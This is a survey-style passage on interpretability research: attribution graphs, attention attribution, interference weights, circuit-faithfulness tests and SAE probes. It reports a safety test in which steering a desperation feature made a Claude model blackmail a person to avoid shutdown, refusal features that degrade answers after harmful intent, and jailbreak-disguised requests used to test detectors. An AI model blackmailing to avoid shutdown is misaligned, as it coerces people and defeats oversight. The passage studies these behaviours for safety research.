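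Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

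The same features helped explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Apparently the familiar name weakened Haiku's default of declining, even though it did not know the answer.

### How often the method works

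The lookup feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, from the example of 36 + 59, was also active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which differs from the method shown in the graphs.

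These case studies are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the published accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies therefore show that certain mechanisms exist on certain prompts, but not how common they are.

### Open models and the effect of size

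Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they could apply the method to open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released the circuit-tracer library, first with per-layer transcoders for small Gemma and Llama models, and later with CLTs and support for a Qwen-3 model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, built their own versions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2, for which researchers already had a circuit to compare against. In the joint review, published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, Lindsey and colleagues report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings.

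Planning was harder to reproduce. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a representation as a plan only if it caused the model to produce a particular later word and shaped the words leading up to it. Predicting the later word with a probe was not enough evidence, because a probe could also predict the later numbers of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

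The simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", but "a" before most other occupations. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. In arithmetic versions of the task, some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". This suggests that their errors did not always come from failing to find the later word.

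In the graphs, planning features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

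Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly. They changed the planning features again while freezing all the others, which blocks any route through the features that promote "an". The effects were much weaker, so the planning features act partly through these intermediate features. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar mechanisms, but far fewer of their planning features were active when the models failed.

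On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. In ordinary prose, steering a model towards a later word produced some of both behaviours, and more in larger models. These results support the method, since it found plans that cause the output in open models, but they don't show that planning a whole line, as Haiku did, is common.

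### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Sometimes this omits the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Work on induction heads had explained this kind of repetition years earlier, so in this respect attribution graphs explained less than the older method.

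The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified B as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. They start from the score behind each attention weight, which is the product of a query and a key:

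$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k$$

An SAE can rewrite both $x_q$ and $x_k$ as sums of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\, \big(v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Suppose a feature at the query position has an activation of 2, a feature at the key position has an activation of 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers read only the largest terms.

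They also need to know which heads carried a given edge of the graph. If the edge spans several layers, it may pass through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

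$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

The disadvantage is that MLP blocks again sit between the features, so links that pass through them may hold only for the prompt under study.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads tended to attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by copying information from the word before it. When the researchers removed this mark from the information the later heads used to choose where to attend, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads had probably been compensating, as in earlier work on self-repair.

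For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features, particularly when the context required choosing an option. Experiments that suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C supported this account. It is less clear how the model computes these features, because error nodes hide some of the inputs.

Kamath and colleagues found a mechanism they had not expected in how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in only the queries of these heads changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated one. Some of the same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 =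 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets most of the attention if every other position scores 0, but very little if one of them scores 8. Researchers still have to look for such competing positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also attributes attention scores to interpretable parts of the queries and keys, and applies the idea to open Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

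### How a harmful purpose changes an answer

Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attention attribution to study a safety-relevant behaviour. Haiku may give the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, without refusing, if the user first states a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Haiku answered all 129 two-option test questions correctly when they were asked plainly, but only 48.1% of them after a statement of harmful intent.

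The researchers considered three explanations and ruled out the first two. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as true, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer in 93% of cases. The second was that the usual heads select the right answer and a later step reverses it, but the heads themselves often attended to the wrong answer.

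The evidence supported the third explanation, that features related to refusal interfere with those heads. One feature that stood out is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. In the heads that select answers, it interacts with features that detect harm, which lowers the attention score of the tokens where those harm features are active. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature did not interact noticeably with the "correct answer" features.

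Steering negatively on this feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect passes through attention. An accuracy near 50% also fits this account, because interference that leaves the two options with similar attention scores would make the choice close to random. If the model were reliably selecting the wrong option instead, accuracy would be close to zero.

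How the mechanism detects harm is less well understood. Suppressing the harm feature on the right answer did not consistently help, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Detection may be spread over several features and layers, and the error terms also interacted with the refusal feature. The base model, before training as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement. Assistant training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

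### Error nodes, inactive features and over-specific features

Attention attribution does not help when the features are missing. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that steals passwords. Haiku refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT had probably seen little text of this kind in training.

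A more accurate CLT leaves less to the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved accuracy by changing how a CLT selects its active features. The usual JumpReLU method controls their number only indirectly, through a penalty. A simpler alternative allows the same number in every layer, although the middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. Cross-Layer TopK fixes the total for each token, here 360 features across 36 layers, and keeps the ones with the largest overall output, whichever layers they come from. Most middle layers received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average.

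On 100 prompts in a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters, the new CLT had an average replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.589 for the JumpReLU version, and a graph completeness of 0.902, compared with 0.897. It also used 20% fewer active features. The gains are modest, and the JumpReLU version may have been a weak baseline, because 41% of its features had stopped firing, compared with 3% for the new method. These scores also don't measure whether the CLT skips steps. The third layer received 13.8 features, more than its low error would suggest, and Zhuo and colleagues link this to early CLT features being able to write to all later layers with little added penalty.

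Even with perfect reconstruction, a graph of active features would leave out inactive ones, which can be essential to an explanation. Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are off, so the graph doesn't contain them. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but they have tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions and looking at features active in at least one of them. This works well, but it requires a second, contrasting prompt, which attribution graphs were supposed to make unnecessary. For future work, they suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on.

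Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, as a general feature for saying "during" would be. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had even narrower features. A related problem is that a specific feature can replace a general one on some inputs, so a feature for American cities might not respond to New York or Los Angeles. Grouping features by hand into supernodes helps with a single graph but makes graphs hard to compare, since different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues expect a solution to need dictionaries with both broad and narrow features, such as the "Matryoshka" SAEs that other groups have proposed.

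### Weights that hold for every prompt

Researchers call the fixed weights between features virtual weights, because each is a product of several matrices rather than a weight the model stores. These weights were readable for refusal as well as addition. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a harmful-request feature in Haiku and found features for many specific kinds of harm. The CLTs they trained without conversations had very few refusal features. This suggests that the model first learns about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that assistant training then connects them to a general feature that leads to refusal.

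Interference is usually an obstacle, though. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trace it to superposition, which creates weights even between unrelated features. These interference weights are a real part of the computation, but they don't help the network and may make its predictions worse.

In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the researchers could tell useful weights from interference by training the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Discarding small weights does not work in general, because in a more realistic toy network many interference weights were as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues say avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

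Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the adjustment described in the previous section for features that are active together, is a way to filter virtual weights that takes little compute. Suppose two features each have a virtual weight of 0.5 to the same later feature. If the first has an average activation of 4 when the later feature is active, and the second only 0.02, their adjusted weights are 2 and 0.01.

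### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic used these adjusted weights to predict which features affect a model's answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026) starts with a question about the colour of grass, which activated several features related to green. Two of them, A and B, looked nearly identical. Both responded to green in computer code, promoted words for green, and were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Suppressing A had no effect, but suppressing B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

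The later features that features A and B connect to explained the difference. Feature A mainly fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. Feature B fed features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that feature A would matter when the answer was a code. To test this, the researchers asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

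To see whether this works more generally, they assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered, and scored the position of the right one:

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

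A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating text, the usual basis for labels, was barely better than guessing. Later features helped much more than promoted tokens. Still, in a group of four features, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the correct feature only from an average rank of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart.

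They also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

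### Interference in a trained language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

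The researchers gave each weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the virtual weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over tokens with probabilities $p$. Suppose a virtual weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the result is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If its probability is 0.0001, the result is about 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

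This happens to "utions", whose weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible continuations. For a feature for Chinese text, however, the largest weights were helpful and promoted pieces of Chinese characters.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. But writing out all the virtual weights had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better filter would make even this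 tiny model readable. They think it is more promising to look for different units, with far fewer weights that matter between them.

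## Tests of whether circuits are real explanations, 2024 to 2026

A circuit can preserve most of a model's performance and still explain it badly. The cut-down indirect-object circuit, for instance, omitted half of the full circuit's heads but came closer to the model's score. In 2024 researchers began to ask whether such scores depended on how they were measured and, soon afterwards, whether a quite different circuit would score just as well.

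### Scores that depend on the test

Testing a circuit by ablation requires choosing how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths, what values to substitute, and at which token positions. Researchers must also choose whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. When they varied these choices on published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, small changes often produced very different faithfulness scores.

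One reason is that the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. If ablated activations are replaced with values from a sentence that has the same grammar but different names, those values still supply the grammar, so the circuit only has to supply information about the names. After zero ablation, it has to supply both. The same circuit can therefore pass the first test and fail the second without either result being wrong.

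Whether a test ablates nodes or edges also matters. Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections between heads but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads, as Miller and colleagues point out. Their figure of 87% is therefore evidence about which heads belong in the circuit, but much weaker evidence about the connections between them. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because their ablations differ, though a benchmark that uses the same ablation for every method can still rank them.

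### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down what an ideal circuit would satisfy and turned it into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The probability that the circuit wins must lie within a small tolerance of ½.
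- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the scores of the intact model. If the remaining network still does better on the prompts that the model finds easy, some of the mechanism is still there.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges again and record the change in the score.

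The tests covered two circuits written into a model by hand and four discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

These standards are so demanding that a circuit reaching 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would never outscore the model. Failing does not make a circuit worthless, and Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks. The failures of minimality matter more in practice, because they mean that some of the edges in published diagrams probably explain nothing. In two of the discovered circuits, the researchers could remove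 a fifth of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Several circuits that all pass

All these tests examine one circuit at a time, so none of them can show that a different circuit would have failed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched for alternative explanations in networks trained on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. As Makou and colleagues summarise the results, many circuits reproduced a network's output without error, the same circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed swap tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

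Having more than one valid circuit is sometimes harmless. In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$, a circuit containing only $a$ and one containing only $b$ can both be perfect, and each describes something the network does. It is more troubling when the circuits imply different algorithms. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is true could check for "at least one" and "not both", or it could check for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". These two procedures give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps, which are what a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify.

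Toy networks could be unusual in this respect. Two studies in 2026 looked for related problems in language models.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani, who found that circuits share most of their parts, measured two properties that faithfulness doesn't measure. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if it matters more to its own task than to others. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

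For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units found in at least half of the examples' circuits. They defined reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. The table shows their results with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts.

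| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap with the circuit that RelP finds for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. Mean ablation and zero ablation led to the same conclusions.

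The result for components is almost unavoidable in the Gemma 2 models. In the base model, the top 10% of components for addition contained, on average, 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. A circuit made of nearly every MLP block will recur on every example and overlap with the circuit for any other task. But attention heads made up at least half of the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, and those circuits were not specific either.

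Ablating the component circuits did much more damage than ablating random components of the same types, so EAP-IG had found parts that matter, but they matter to most tasks. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words the task made relevant. Addition was an exception. Ablating only the components in its circuit that were not shared with another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

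The last row of the table is perhaps the most worrying, because the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The components shared by the EAP-IG and RelP circuits made up less than a quarter of either one, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

A preliminary result from Li and Subramani, based on SAE features in one Gemma 2 model, suggests that features are about as specific as neurons but much less consistent than components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components on every task. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

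The indirect-object task suggests why reuse was low. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own most important features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. If one feature represents "Mary" and another represents "Anna", the two sentences will have different feature lists even if the model processes them in the same way. Low reuse is therefore compatible with a common mechanism, but a list of shared features can omit the ones that produce the answer.

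### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target word next. They drew the words from four frequency bands, matched for word length, and from a control group that reflected natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

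At first, the models seemed to treat rare and common words differently. Circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands, and circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. Circuits found on rarer words also worked better on common words than circuits found on common words did on rarer ones, with accuracies of 92.1% and 71.7% in the largest model.

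The researchers then tested the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuit. They added each condition's edges to the core shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Edges needed only for rare words should raise accuracy only on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

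An advantage of about 2 to 3 points remained on the edges' own condition. It was not significant with mean ablation and nearly disappeared with zero ablation, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the original ablation method. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the alternative ablations damaged some circuits so badly that a small difference would have been hard to detect.

Repeating the search provided further evidence. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data used to find the others. This would be expected if the model has interchangeable routes, because ACDC removes edges one at a time and a small difference in the data can determine which of several adequate routes survives. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the final word with the state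 from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer to the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, although one of the five models showed a reliable advantage of 1.9 points on a circuit's own band. The conclusion applies only to connections between whole components, so ACDC would not detect a head that used different features for rare and common words. It would also be a mistake to infer a shared mechanism from shared components. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same indirect-object head can carry different internal signals under different sentence templates.

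### Why keeping a node's other edges inflates the score

Researchers can test a circuit of edges in two ways. An edge-level test ablates every edge outside the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three, the source-level test also keeps the other 197.

Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core of edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, the core got about 12% of the answers right in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, an increase of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The core lacks many connections the task needs, but it contains the nodes they start from, so the source-level test restores them.

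The 85-point figure applies to this deliberately incomplete core. The complete circuits in the same model averaged 88% at edge level, so they could have gained at most 12 points. More generally, two circuits with different edges but the same sending nodes get the same source-level score, so the test can't distinguish them. Ablating whole nodes is a suitable test of whether certain heads matter, but not of the connections between them. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies have used node-level or source-level tests.

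### A control in which the mechanisms differ

Makou and colleagues built a task with two known routes to an answer to check that the method could find separate mechanisms where they exist. Without this check, a failure to find them would mean little. A single token at the start of the prompt determines which rule the model must follow. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

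The researchers trained ten small transformers, seven of which learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they ablated the attention heads in the last three of the four layers and then, separately, the MLP blocks in those layers. In six models, ablating the heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse, so these models had two different mechanisms.

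The circuit search detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different rules averaged 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing. But the two mechanisms were about as distinct as they could be, so the control does not show that the search would detect a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

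### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research is prone to false positives like those in a 2009 brain-scanning study. Neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotional content, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Similarly, if an interpretability method finds a plausible explanation in a network with random weights, finding one in a trained network is not enough to show that the network learned it.

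The paper's simplest example is a randomly initialised BERT that reads 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could predict from its activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. A random network still passes on information about the words it reads, so the probe's success is no evidence that the network computes sentiment. Causal methods can also mislead, since the exhaustive toy studies found many incompatible explanations for random networks. Earlier sections described similar results, including learned masks that partly reproduced a behaviour in a network with scrambled weights.

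The proposed remedy has two parts. The simpler one is to run the whole analysis again on randomised networks and compare the scores. With $B$ such networks, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, the p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. Researchers can choose the comparison to suit the claim, for example by randomising a single block or using a partly trained version of the model. Many of these controls need no retraining. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because it shows only that training produced something, and the proposed explanation of it could still be wrong.

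The second part treats an explanation as a simplified model that predicts how the network will respond to interventions. Its error is the average gap between prediction and result:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{result of intervention } q,\ \text{prediction of } e)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $q$ is an intervention from a list the researcher states in advance, and $D$ measures the gap. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several are tied, the researcher should report all of them.

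More varied interventions can break a tie. Take $\max(a,b)$ again, with both values at 1 and an ablation that sets a value to 0:

| | Ablate $b$ | Ablate $a$ | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only $a$ matters" predicts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Only $b$ matters" predicts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Either is enough" predicts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The network gives | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A faithfulness test ablates only what lies outside the proposed circuit. It uses the first column for circuit $a$ and the second for circuit $b$, so both pass. Only "either is enough" is right in all three columns. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues follows the same logic.

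### How much depends on there being one circuit

If a model has several routes to an answer, several circuits can be correct, and the only mistake is calling one of them *the* circuit. Self-repair shows that such redundancy exists, but it is less clear how much of the variation between circuits it explains. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that ACDC gives different results on repeated runs and that different circuits can do the same job. They say their results are consistent with independent pathways in the model, but that proving this would require targeted ablation of several of the circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that models may also develop general-purpose parts that many tasks use. If so, a circuit that is not specific to one task correctly includes those parts. But a method that finds explanations in random networks is still flawed, even if trained models are redundant.

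Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem because each one describes a single prompt. It does not matter if features in the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" are absent from the graph for another city. The graph still depends on the method, since the two kinds of transcoder gave graphs with different numbers of steps for the Copenhagen prompt.

Claims that rest on a targeted intervention are the least affected. For example, replacing Texas features with California features in Haiku showed that those features can control the answer. That remains true even if ten other circuits would also pass a faithfulness test, though the rest of the diagram could still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly points out that two incompatible algorithms can score equally well on a swap test.

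In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of several Pythia models. They used RelP only to propose neurons, then tested the candidates by replacing their activations with an average and by swapping in activations from a sentence whose subject had the other number. The 1-billion-parameter model had learned agreement after about 2% of its training, when two attention heads controlled it. Later a different head took over, although accuracy changed little, from 99.0% to 94.8%. By the end, 18 neurons and that one head carried most of the effect, and the same circuit worked on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. The interventions on the heads show that the two circuits reflect a real change in the model and not noise in the search.

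### Checks for a new circuit

Taken together, these studies imply a fairly concrete set of tests for anyone who proposes a circuit:

1. State every choice in the ablation method, and repeat the main result with at least one other kind of ablation.
2. If the explanation includes connections, test it at edge level.
3. Repeat the search on fresh samples and keep the edges that most runs find. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Combining runs in this way raised their circuits' accuracy by about 5 points.
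4. Run a second discovery method, and report the disagreement if the circuits differ.
5. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and the whole analysis with the same analysis of a randomised network.
6. Ablate the circuit and measure the damage to other tasks as well as its own.
7. Before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms, test each on the other's inputs.
8. Use the circuit to predict the result of an intervention that played no part in finding it.

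Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran several of these checks in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how four models choose between a living and a non-living continuation, as in "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Using EAP-IG, they found circuits that were at least 85% faithful and contained 1.74% of the edges in a Qwen 3 model and 7–13% in the others. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful, and ablating the discovered edges showed that they were also necessary. Three searches on different samples gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. These circuits were much more stable than the ACDC circuits for copying words, perhaps because EAP-IG averages its scores over many prompts instead of removing edges one by one. A different method might still have found other edges.

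Punzo and colleagues used only the sentence pairs on which a model made the intended distinction, about half of the total, so the circuits describe only how the models succeed. On related animacy tasks, the circuits worked well or poorly depending on the model and dataset. The researchers therefore advise against treating any of these circuits as a universal animacy circuit.

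## The dispute over whether features must be extracted first, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, most research on fine-grained circuits began by extracting features and then traced how they interacted. Two sets of results made researchers doubt that extraction was necessary. SAE features did worse than simpler tools on practical tasks, and circuits of ordinary neurons were about as small as circuits of features.

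### SAE features as detectors of harmful requests

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations from a few active features. But nobody knows a model's true features, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test, reasoning that if SAEs capture the concepts a model uses, they should be competitive with existing methods on some task that matters apart from evaluating SAEs.

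The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of an activation. The team compared it with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

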